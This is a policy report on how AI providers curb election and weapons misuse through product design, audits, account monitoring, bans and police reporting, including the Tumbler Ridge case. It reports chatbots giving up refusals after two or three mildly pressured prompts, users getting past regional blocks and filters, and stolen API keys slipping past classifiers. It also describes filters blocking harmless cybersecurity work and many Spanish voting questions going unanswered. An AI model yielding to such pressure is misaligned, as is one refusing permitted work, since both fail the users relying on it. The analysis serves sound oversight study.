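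OpenAI partly remedies this by letting users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex easily retry a prompt on a less capable model when GPT-5.6 blocks it. The company introduced this option because its stricter cybersecurity filters were hindering harmless work, but it would suit chemistry too. Most teachers and many clinicians don't need the strongest model, and a weaker one gives an attacker less help. The option would be less useful to research chemists, who are more likely to need the abilities that make the strongest model dangerous.

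## Limiting election misuse through product design

A classifier that reads only the text of a political message often can't tell deception from sincerity. "I queued for three hours at the library and went home without voting" is a fair complaint from a voter who did that, but an attempt to keep people at home if someone posts it under the names of forty invented residents. The classifier gives both the same score, so any threshold blocks both or neither. Claude Opus 4.7 could get a perfect score on Anthropic's election prompts only because the wording of the harmful requests gave them away, and a careful manipulator leaves such clues out.

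Providers therefore also change what the product shows and what it can make. Voting data, web search and restricted answers are meant to prevent unintentional errors, such as giving a voter the wrong registration deadline. Cartoon-style images, watermarks and advertising bans are aimed at people who want to mislead or sway voters, for example by making a fake photograph of officials burning ballots.

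### Links and live voting data

When someone asks Claude.ai about voter registration, polling places, election dates or the ballot, a banner appears with a link to TurboVote, an information service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. The model still writes its own answer, which can include a wrong date, and the banner helps only users who click through to the right one.

Some providers go further and put election data into the conversation itself. By 20 October 2026, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works' information on registration, deadlines and voting locations, in every language the chatbot supports in the United States. Democracy Works compiles the information with state and local election officials and watches for changes, and ChatGPT adds links to official sources. After the polls close, ChatGPT shows live vote counts from the Associated Press (AP) for US and Brazilian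 elections. Google was adding data from the same two suppliers to its Gemini app and the AI features of its search engine (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). Anthropic also announced that it would add Democracy Works' state-specific information to Claude.ai conversations.

This should work well for facts that officials decide and publish, such as a deadline. It helps less with questions about candidates, which OpenAI doesn't mention in its description of the voting data. Three large companies now depend on one nonprofit, so a mistake in its data could reach the users of all three. Smaller providers may have nothing similar. Perplexity, an AI search company, opened an election hub with AP and Democracy Works data in November 2024, but Bernard found it inactive in June 2026.

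### Searching the web before answering

A model's training data ends at some date, and candidates and voting rules change after it. Web search can provide current information, but only if the model uses it. Anthropic tested how often its models did so with more than 200 questions about the midterms, each worded three ways. Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. Otherwise, the models relied on their training data.

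Anthropic measured whether the models searched but didn't measure whether their answers were right. A search can return a page that is old, about another state or written to mislead. According to NPR, the US public radio network, campaigns and influence operations now write web content so that chatbots will repeat it. Search therefore reduces one kind of mistake but gives manipulators a new way to influence chatbots' answers. They don't need an account with the chatbot company, so the company has no account to ban.

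### Google's restricted answers

Google has at times avoided the problem by keeping its AI from answering election questions. In June 2026, Bernard found that ordinary Google search still left out AI-written text on elections, although Gemini and AI Mode, the search engine's chat interface, now answered such questions.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) documents a change in the format of Google's AI summaries on or around 2 February, while the organisation's researchers were collecting answers from them. Before the change, the summaries averaged about 225 words and 3.7 links. Afterwards, many election questions produced only a single line of text and a list of links, 9.6 on average. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got summaries. The change was uneven, and on some later days the summaries came back.

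Showing only links instead of a written summary removes the risk that the summary will give a wrong deadline, but voters have to work out which of ten links to trust. The written summaries had mentioned the state's official election site 55.6% of the time, and the link lists had no text that could recommend it. When the researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, its answer mentioned both accuracy and making search more profitable. This is weak evidence of Google's reasons, since a chatbot may have no reliable information about its maker's decisions.

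By September, Google was adding official election information to its AI summaries as well as to AI Mode and Gemini. It had largely shifted from withholding answers to basing them on better data.

### Cartoon-style images

OpenAI now has ChatGPT use a cartoon style for images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. Someone who asks for an image of officials burning ballots gets an illustration, which viewers are less likely to mistake for evidence of a real event.

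This design helps because the product doesn't have to work out the user's motive. The picture is still usable for satire but much less useful for manipulation. But the system has to recognise the request, and a picture can deceive without showing interference. For example, a realistic image of an ordinary queue becomes misleading when someone adds a caption naming a polling station that had no queue. A cartoon can also carry a false election date. OpenAI's rules against interference and discouraging voters apply to cartoons too, but drawing an image as a cartoon doesn't enforce them.

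Google has announced "additional protections" against misleading election images without explaining how they work.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

OpenAI labels the images its tools generate in two ways. SynthID, developed by Google, puts an invisible watermark in the image that software can detect. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a record of where the image came from, with a cryptographic signature that helps the information travel securely. The record can contain more information, but the watermark is better at surviving screenshots and other changes to the image.

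Anyone can upload an image to OpenAI's checking tool, which looks for both signals. Google lets people check for SynthID in Gemini, Search and Chrome.

A positive result means that the image probably came from one of these tools. A negative result is much less informative, because the image could be a real photograph, the output of another company's generator, or a fake from which someone removed the signals. Bernard notes that OpenAI itself warns of this last possibility.

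A watermark also doesn't distinguish deception from satire, and it helps only if someone checks for it, which few people do before sharing a picture. OpenAI hopes social media companies will consider such signals when deciding which political content to recommend. That would probably do more than a public checking tool, but OpenAI doesn't control those companies.

Text is harder to cover with watermarks. OpenAI's SynthID partnership is for images, so a fake resident's post written with ChatGPT would carry no SynthID watermark. Google apparently applies SynthID to text as well.

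### Bans on political advertising

OpenAI began showing ads in some of its consumer products in 2026 but refused political ones for this election cycle, so a campaign can't pay to appear next to ChatGPT's answers. The rule is fairly easy to enforce because advertisers have to submit their ads and pay for them. It applies to honest and deceptive campaigns alike.

Google sells political advertising. Advertisers must complete verification, disclose synthetic or digitally altered content, and say who paid for the ads. Google publishes the ads in a transparency report.

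OpenAI's ban covers only where an advertisement runs, so a campaign could still make one with an AI tool and run it on television or social media. Only OpenAI's separate rule on mass campaign messages would restrict using ChatGPT to make the advertisement. The ban also does not affect the websites that campaigns write for chatbots to cite.

### How accurate the answers were

The main audits before the 3 November midterms tested how chatbots answered questions about voting, so they give some evidence on voting data and web search but hardly any on cartoon images, watermarks or advertising bans.

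Chatbots had improved a good deal since the previous national election. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an early 2024 audit in which a majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One model's answer was that California voters could vote by text message, which no US state allows. In late 2025, the States United researchers found verifiable errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. A few months later, they found none in 402 answers.

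But they asked a limited set of questions about three states and counted omissions separately. When they asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. Forum AI found many more factual errors, with at least one in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The gap between 0% and 36% probably comes more from differences in the questions and the definition of an error than from any change in the chatbots.

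The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, published a more detailed test. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states in June, in English and in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 questions were ordinary ones about voting. The researchers compared the answers with official sources and accepted only those that were correct, current and complete enough to act on. The table shows the share of answers to ordinary questions that met this standard.

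| Model | English | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | about 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Most of the failures in English were omissions, such as leaving out a deadline or a way to prove identity. About 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong, including two in which Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November. Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 95% of the time in Anthropic's test and had search available here too, so web search alone isn't enough to prevent these failures.

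The other five questions for each state contained false or misleading claims, for instance about non-citizens voting. The models handled these much better, and none endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. Chatbots thus seem fairly good at resisting well-known rumours but worse at explaining how to post a ballot in a particular state.

These figures describe difficult cases, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies. They asked each question only once per model and language. They tested every model except Meta's through an API, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards of the consumer app.

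### The study of seven chatbots

The largest audit came from a US nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, and its founder, Gardner (2026), under the title *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. It covers 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The consultancy Dewey Digital carried out the research. It took its questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions and asked them about every candidate in 63 close races for Congress and governor. The questions covered voting rules and candidates' backgrounds, policies and chances of winning.

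In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% of all the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. This kind of mistake is especially harmful because the voter may discover it only when it is too late to register.

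Across questions of all kinds, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of these errors. On voting questions, the overall rate of wrong or outdated answers, 13.9%, is a poor estimate for any particular chatbot. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If each product contributed equally to the October sample, the other four averaged about 7%.

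Spanish speakers again got less help, with 32% of voting questions in Spanish leading to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The researchers also asked about attacks on Democratic candidates but not Republican ones, so that part of the study can't show whether chatbots treat the two parties alike.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' responses, which NPR reported alongside the findings on 2 November, the day before the election. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of their work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

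Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since the banner and the default instructions are part of Claude.ai. But a banner doesn't correct the answer above it, and people who use Claude through another company's app may get the version without these safeguards. A published comparison of answers to the same questions in the app and through the API would settle most of the dispute.

### Three thousand voter guides

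A 48% figure also circulated before the election, and many readers will have misunderstood it. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, presented it as "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but it has a different meaning in the *Washington Post* investigation it comes from.

For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six popular chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. The chatbots left out the address's congressional district in 48% of the guides. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. Overall, they gave the right district in about 41% of guides and a wrong one in about 11%.

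Omitting the district is a failure in a voter guide, because every voter had a House race on the ballot. But naming the wrong district is more harmful, because it leads people to consider candidates they can't vote for. This difference also affects how the products rank. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest district errors, mostly because they usually didn't name a district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five.

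There are roughly as many guides as US counties, so the chatbots apparently got mostly different addresses. Each got several hundred, so this shouldn't much affect large differences between chatbots, but it could affect small ones.

Some guides had worse errors than a wrong district. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Claude listed two Wyoming candidates for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction as Senate candidates.

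Schaul and Duncan traced some of the mistakes to websites written with the help of AI tools. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the error. He wasn't trying to deceive voters, but someone who was could have gotten false information into ChatGPT's answers the same way.

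The chatbots usually warned that their guides might be wrong or sent users to an official lookup tool. The warning often appeared below hundreds of words of confident detail. Jevin West, a co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, thought disclaimers were of limited use but saw the separate links in ChatGPT and Claude as a step in the right direction.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded by pointing to their partnerships with Democracy Works. The *Post* had rightly concluded that these did not prevent significant errors, but OpenAI announced only four days before the investigation appeared that its connection was live, so much of the testing probably came earlier. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and stopped it from making voter guides. OpenAI also seemed to change how ChatGPT responded to such requests after the reporters got in touch. Companies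 can evidently fix such problems quickly, which makes it more awkward that journalists found them less than two weeks before an election.

The number of voters the errors reached is uncertain. The *Post* cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, while Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey that puts the share among voters at 8%.

How much the errors matter also depends on where voters would otherwise get their information. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few people would spend hours researching candidates at a county office. A year earlier he would have recommended a web search over a chatbot, but he thought chatbots were becoming more accurate. None of these audits included a group of voters using a search engine, so they can't show whether chatbots left people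 better or worse informed.

### When chatbots recommend candidates

NPR also tested whether chatbots would tell people how to vote. Reporters asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about five kinds of New York race, from governor to state assembly. They posed as a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulation and an independent worried about the cost of living.

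All five chatbots refused at first. After two or three prompts with mild pressure, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who matched their views. None gave the independent a list. The seven-chatbot study calls such answers "leaky refusals".

OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately tried to elicit a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. The test can't measure how often voters get such lists, but it shows that ChatGPT stops refusing under very little pressure, and a hesitant voter might well ask two or three times.

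Anthropic said that Claude produced the lists in response to the criteria in NPR's prompts, and that it had recently updated Claude.ai's default instructions to handle these requests better. Matching candidates' positions to a voter's stated priorities is, in principle, different from recommending a candidate. Many voting-advice websites do this, and it can be useful if the positions are correct. But when a chatbot says it won't recommend anyone and then produces a list, the user can't easily tell what the list means.

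The law can also differ between countries. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incidents database, describes a study by the campaign group Ekō, which found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had recommended candidates before Brazil's elections. According to the entry, this violated electoral law.

Anthropic also said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. Such requests were probably more common closer to the vote. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in its earlier one-week analysis.

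Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. Voters tend to know least about these contests, and web searches often find little about them. Velez warned that current tools probably favour more vocal candidates, so a chatbot's list could reflect who has published the most as well as who best matches the voter.

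## Watching accounts: bans, exemptions and reports to the police

Restrictions on images and advertising apply to every user of a product, whereas account monitoring identifies particular users whose behaviour over days or weeks suggests a forbidden purpose. The provider can then ban them, warn other companies or report them to the police. Monitoring also gives the provider a second chance to catch someone who got past the filters.

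### From a signal to a ban

Many investigations start with an automatic flag. Besides its live filters, Anthropic runs classifiers that check conversations afterwards, a practice it calls offline monitoring. These classifiers don't have to work in real time, so they can use more computing power and detect jailbreaks that the live filters missed.

Other investigations start with a tip. OpenAI began investigating a network of scammers in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Tips like this help because each company has only part of the evidence. A social network has records of when someone created a page and which country they manage it from, while the chatbot company has the drafts and the instructions that produced them.

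People then review the case. They decide separately whether the user broke the rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). The bar for telling the police is much higher, so OpenAI does not report most of the users it bans.

For an influence operation, investigators also have to work out which accounts belong together. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes users, very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, who generated articles and comments about the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader. They wrote their prompts in English or Russian but asked for text in Argentinian Spanish. Some accounts produced the articles, and others produced comments on them that seemed to come from ordinary readers. One user asked ChatGPT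 to help carry out instructions that required every fake account to post 20 times a day.

Once a provider identifies a network, it bans the accounts. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI also took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. It gave other companies and the authorities "indicators", which are details that help them search their own records for the same people.

Some bans are mistakes. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of those appealed. These figures cover bans for every reason, not just elections and weapons. The low reversal rate may mean most bans were justified, but Anthropic was judging its own decisions, and some wrongly banned users probably switched to another chatbot without appealing.

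### What investigators can't see

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes each message and answer after processing it. Live filters can still check each message as it arrives, but investigators can't read it later or connect an employee's questions from one week to the next.

Since Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has kept logs for 30 days, which solves only part of this problem. If a weapons project lasts 60 days, the logs cover at most half of it, and the company would have to keep flagged conversations longer to see the rest.

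Privacy law and the companies' own promises also limit who may read stored conversations and why. Staff usually look at an account only after a flag or a tip, so an operation that triggers neither can go unnoticed even if the provider has stored all of its conversations.

Much of the activity also happens outside the chatbot. Investigators can see that someone asked for fifty comments, but they have to search social networks to find out whether anyone posted them. They often depend on what users write about themselves, which may be false or exaggerated. For example, OpenAI based its estimates of how much money scammers took mainly on the scammers' own messages, and it couldn't verify them.

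### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. The six-part plan included spreading negative comments, sending politicians complaints from email accounts that posed as foreign residents, and accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings.

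ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six parts, all but the one about Inner Mongolia, so the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI learned about the campaign from these messages. The user had also been using ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers. ChatGPT had refused to help with the planning but had edited the reports, which gave investigators most of their information.

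OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the status report that meant "right-wing symbiont" and found it on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes that didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. By 28 November, no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI examined had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI had probably found only part of the campaign, because the user reported that social networks had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

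OpenAI banned the user, but this couldn't stop a campaign that was already running without ChatGPT. The social networks probably did more to limit it by removing the accounts that posted the material. The ban also meant that OpenAI could no longer observe the wider programme. A provider that leaves such an account open to watch it may learn more, but it also keeps serving someone it knows is harassing people.

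### Two Russian operations in Africa and beyond

A tip from Meta exposed the operation that OpenAI calls "No Bell". A user who was probably in Russia had ChatGPT write social media posts and long articles about African politics, most of which praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, but found his byline on 53 articles.

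OpenAI doesn't mention any refusals in this case. An article praising Russia's role in Africa is an ordinary political opinion, and the deception was in the invented author and the Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. The user also told ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, apparently to hide that a machine had written the text. On one Ghanaian news site, someone had deleted the dashes, which left the article garbled.

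One of the Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. The operation did better with established African news websites, which published the Godsin articles, giving them some credibility. Meta banned the pages and OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account. But the user had already tried Google's Gemini and could have continued with that or another model.

The second operation, "Fish Food", had a much larger audience. OpenAI linked a set of accounts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users generated posts for Rybar's own channels and batches of comments for accounts that declared no connection to Rybar. OpenAI confirmed this by finding exact matches for the generated text online.

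In one of these batches, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and six different accounts on X each posted one. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the same prompt produced all the tweets, the difference in reach probably had much more to do with the accounts than with the writing.

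The main user also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. Other prompts concerned the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon and a possible campaign in Madagascar. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these plans, so they may have been only sales pitches.

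Banning the accounts deprived Rybar of a convenient source of text and translations but didn't affect its following on Telegram and X, which was more valuable. Other models can also write tweets. This limits what any chatbot company can achieve against an established propaganda network. A ban probably hurts a small operation more, particularly one whose staff don't speak their audience's language, but many other tools also offer cheap translation.

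These cases can't show how common such operations are or how well providers detect them, because they are only the ones that OpenAI found and chose to publish. Two of the three users had also made detection easier by discussing their plans with the chatbot. View counts are also weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

### Accounts that could support biological weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They covered seven areas, including influence operations, biological misuse and conventional weapons, but none specifically for chemical weapons.

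Five of the cases concerned biology. According to McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the users got around Claude's regional blocks and also tried to hide the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the users were researchers doing advanced work with both peaceful and harmful applications. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

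This doesn't show that the five groups were building weapons. A researcher might hide their location because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their country, and might describe a project vaguely to avoid a filter that has blocked harmless questions before. But a weapons programme would have the same reasons to hide, and Anthropic can't visit the laboratory to check. When the possible harm is a pandemic, banning such accounts on suspicion seems reasonable, even if some of the researchers were harmless.

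These users also had more expertise than the science graduate Anthropic had in mind when it designed its first weapons safeguards. Advanced researchers ask fewer elementary questions and can plausibly explain why they ask difficult ones. They may also be better able to continue without Claude, so a ban might delay them less.

Almost all the misuse across the seven areas involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and, with one exception, none involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos. Fable's stricter biology filters may have helped, but Fable and Mythos were also available for only part of the period. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse", WDBO reported, because it selected the most notable and novel ones.

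The methods should partly carry over to chemical weapons. Hidden locations, linked accounts and false explanations are suspicious whatever the subject. A worrying series of questions would be harder to recognise, because many more people have ordinary reasons to ask about toxic chemicals than about dangerous viruses.

### Users with fewer restrictions

Under its 2025 safeguards, Anthropic exempts certain customers from its live weapons classifiers if their work requires answers that the classifiers would block. Its staff vet each customer by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a similar programme for vetted customers in the life sciences and biodefence, who can get detailed answers on dual-use subjects but no help with turning an organism into a weapon.

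Both schemes vet mainly organisations. If a pharmaceutical company with 300 chemists passes every check, the provider learns a good deal about the company but very little about each chemist. One of them could misuse the access, and the company's own supervision would then matter more than the provider's vetting.

Someone could also steal an exempt customer's access. Software that uses a model through an API identifies itself with a key, which works like a long password. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name, and the classifiers won't block them. Anthropic therefore sets security requirements for exempt customers, monitors how they use the model and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, including on markets where people sell them.

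Exempt customers normally ask questions that resemble an attacker's, so flags reveal little about them. Investigators have to look for changes, such as requests unrelated to the customer's stated work, and they need a log to do so. A provider would be unwise to grant a customer both an exemption and a zero-data-retention contract, because there would be neither a live filter nor a record.

Exemptions still seem safer than weakening the filters for everyone, as long as the exempt group stays small enough for people to check.

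### The account that OpenAI banned before a shooting

The best-known failure of account monitoring involved a ChatGPT user in Canada whom OpenAI's automated systems flagged in June 2025 for activity related to violence, rather than elections or chemical weapons. According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to Canadian ministers, the systems flagged the user's conversations several times and employees debated whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case.

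On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack.

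At the time of the ban, OpenAI's standard for referring a case to the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). The reviewers found no credible and imminent planning, so the case fell below that threshold, even though the detection system had worked and the reviewers had enforced the usage policy.

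The ban did not keep the user away from ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned people who open new accounts, but it found this user's second account only after the police had released her name. A banned propagandist or would-be poisoner can also sign up again, and the provider may then know less about them because the new account has no record of past misuse.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but a call might also have changed little. The police already knew about the shooter and had seized firearms from the household, according to *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. The lawful owner, who was not the shooter, later petitioned for their return. A report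 from OpenAI could have given the police newer evidence of the shooter's thinking, but whether they would have acted on it depends partly on what the conversations contained.

The public can't judge that yet. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). British Columbia's privacy commissioner also asked for information about the company's policies and the shooter's interactions with its products, and ordered OpenAI to hand it over in September. The company has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

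### What OpenAI changed

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary set out the company's changes. Under the new criteria, OpenAI may refer a case to the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account from June 2025 if the company discovered it today.

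This change would also matter for a chemical attack. Someone who asks about toxic substances over several weeks may never mention a victim or a date, so a rule that requires both would miss them until very late. A more flexible rule catches more of these cases but relies more on the reviewer's judgment, and two reviewers could easily disagree about the same conversation.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds at which its systems flag violence. O'Leary said the company had begun revising its referral criteria several months before the letter. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If the new criteria were in place before February, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned.

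Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked for such a review. He said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had confirmed on 4 March that the company was re-examining old cases (Tumbler RidgeLines, *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*). When BetaKit published *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, an OpenAI spokesperson had described the other changes but had not specifically confirmed this one.

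### Whether companies should have to report

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants the law to set a clear threshold at which an AI company must contact the police. According to paNOW, he argued that this would protect companies as well as the public, because companies could answer privacy complaints by pointing to the law. A legal threshold would also apply to every provider. At present, a conversation that leads to a police visit when held with one chatbot might lead to no action with another.

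A more basic argument is that a company shouldn't decide alone whether strangers are in danger. It has commercial reasons to avoid both scandals and a reputation for informing on its customers, and neither is a good guide to public safety.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes mandatory reporting at a lower threshold because of the risk to privacy. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that they now discuss equally private matters with chatbots. A company can report only what it has looked for, so a duty to report could become a duty to monitor everyone more closely.

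Critics also predict that companies will report too many users. A company that faces penalties for missing a threat, but none for a false alarm, will send the police anything ambiguous. Real attackers are so rare that most of the reports would concern innocent people, much as most flags for chemical weapons do. Police could lose time on these reports, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. People with violent thoughts might stop talking to a chatbot that could have referred them to a counsellor.

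Companies already report images of child sexual abuse in large numbers, but most of those reports involve little judgment. Of the roughly 14,800 that Anthropic counted in the first half of 2026, about 85% came from matching files against known images. Only 193 were in a category that includes grooming, trafficking and imminent danger to a child, which are the closest equivalent to a violent threat. Violent threats take more judgment because there is no database of known threats to match a conversation against, and the same sentence can be a plan, a story or a joke.

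The main difficulty is where to set the threshold for reporting. A law that covered only specific and imminent plans would lead to few false reports, but it probably would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, since OpenAI's reviewers had looked for such plans and found none. A law broad enough to cover that account would also cover many conversations that lead to nothing. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thought a reporting rule should be considered but objected to treating it as an easy step that people had overlooked, according to 620 CKRM. Owen and Hayes, who want a regulator for chatbots, also cautioned against starting with a duty to report, according to their Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy at McGill University.

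Nobody outside the companies knows how many people they report to the police or whether their standards differ much. Requiring them to publish their criteria and the number of referrals they make would be a sensible first step. It would not help with cases that fall just below a company's own threshold, which are the hardest to decide.

### What the law requires so far

Canada has not yet passed a law that makes chatbot companies report violent threats. The government's Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would mostly require them to disclose their reporting practices. Regulated chatbot services would have to file a safety plan that includes their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. They would also have to state how many notifications they made and to which agencies. The sections on chatbots do not require companies to notify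 anyone, and the words "if any" suggest that a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria.

The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This might help a person in distress, but it would be unlikely to deter someone determined to carry out an attack, who would also learn from the interruption to be more careful about what they type.

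A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. The guidance would probably influence companies' criteria even without a formal duty, since few would want to have to justify ignoring it after an attack. Companies that break the law could face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5% of their global revenue, whichever is greater.

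British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill in June, although it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). By 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (howardalaw, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

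California's and the EU's incident-reporting rules mainly concern model failures and the resulting harm, and neither creates a general duty to report a threatening user. The Canadian bill's disclosure rule would cover a user who seemed to be planning a chemical attack, but not someone running an influence operation, because that doesn't threaten anyone with death or serious injury. Providers would still decide for themselves whether to warn a government or a social network about such an operation.

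## Testing guardrails and repairing them

Providers can't take back an answer by banning the user's account, so they try to find the weaknesses in their safeguards before an attacker does. They pay or invite red-teamers to try to break the safeguards, then fix the weaknesses found and test again. Campaigners and government auditors also run their own tests.

The results are easy to misread because safeguards that four people broke in one test can be as strong as safeguards that nobody broke in another, if one test ran longer, paid participants more or used a different definition of success.

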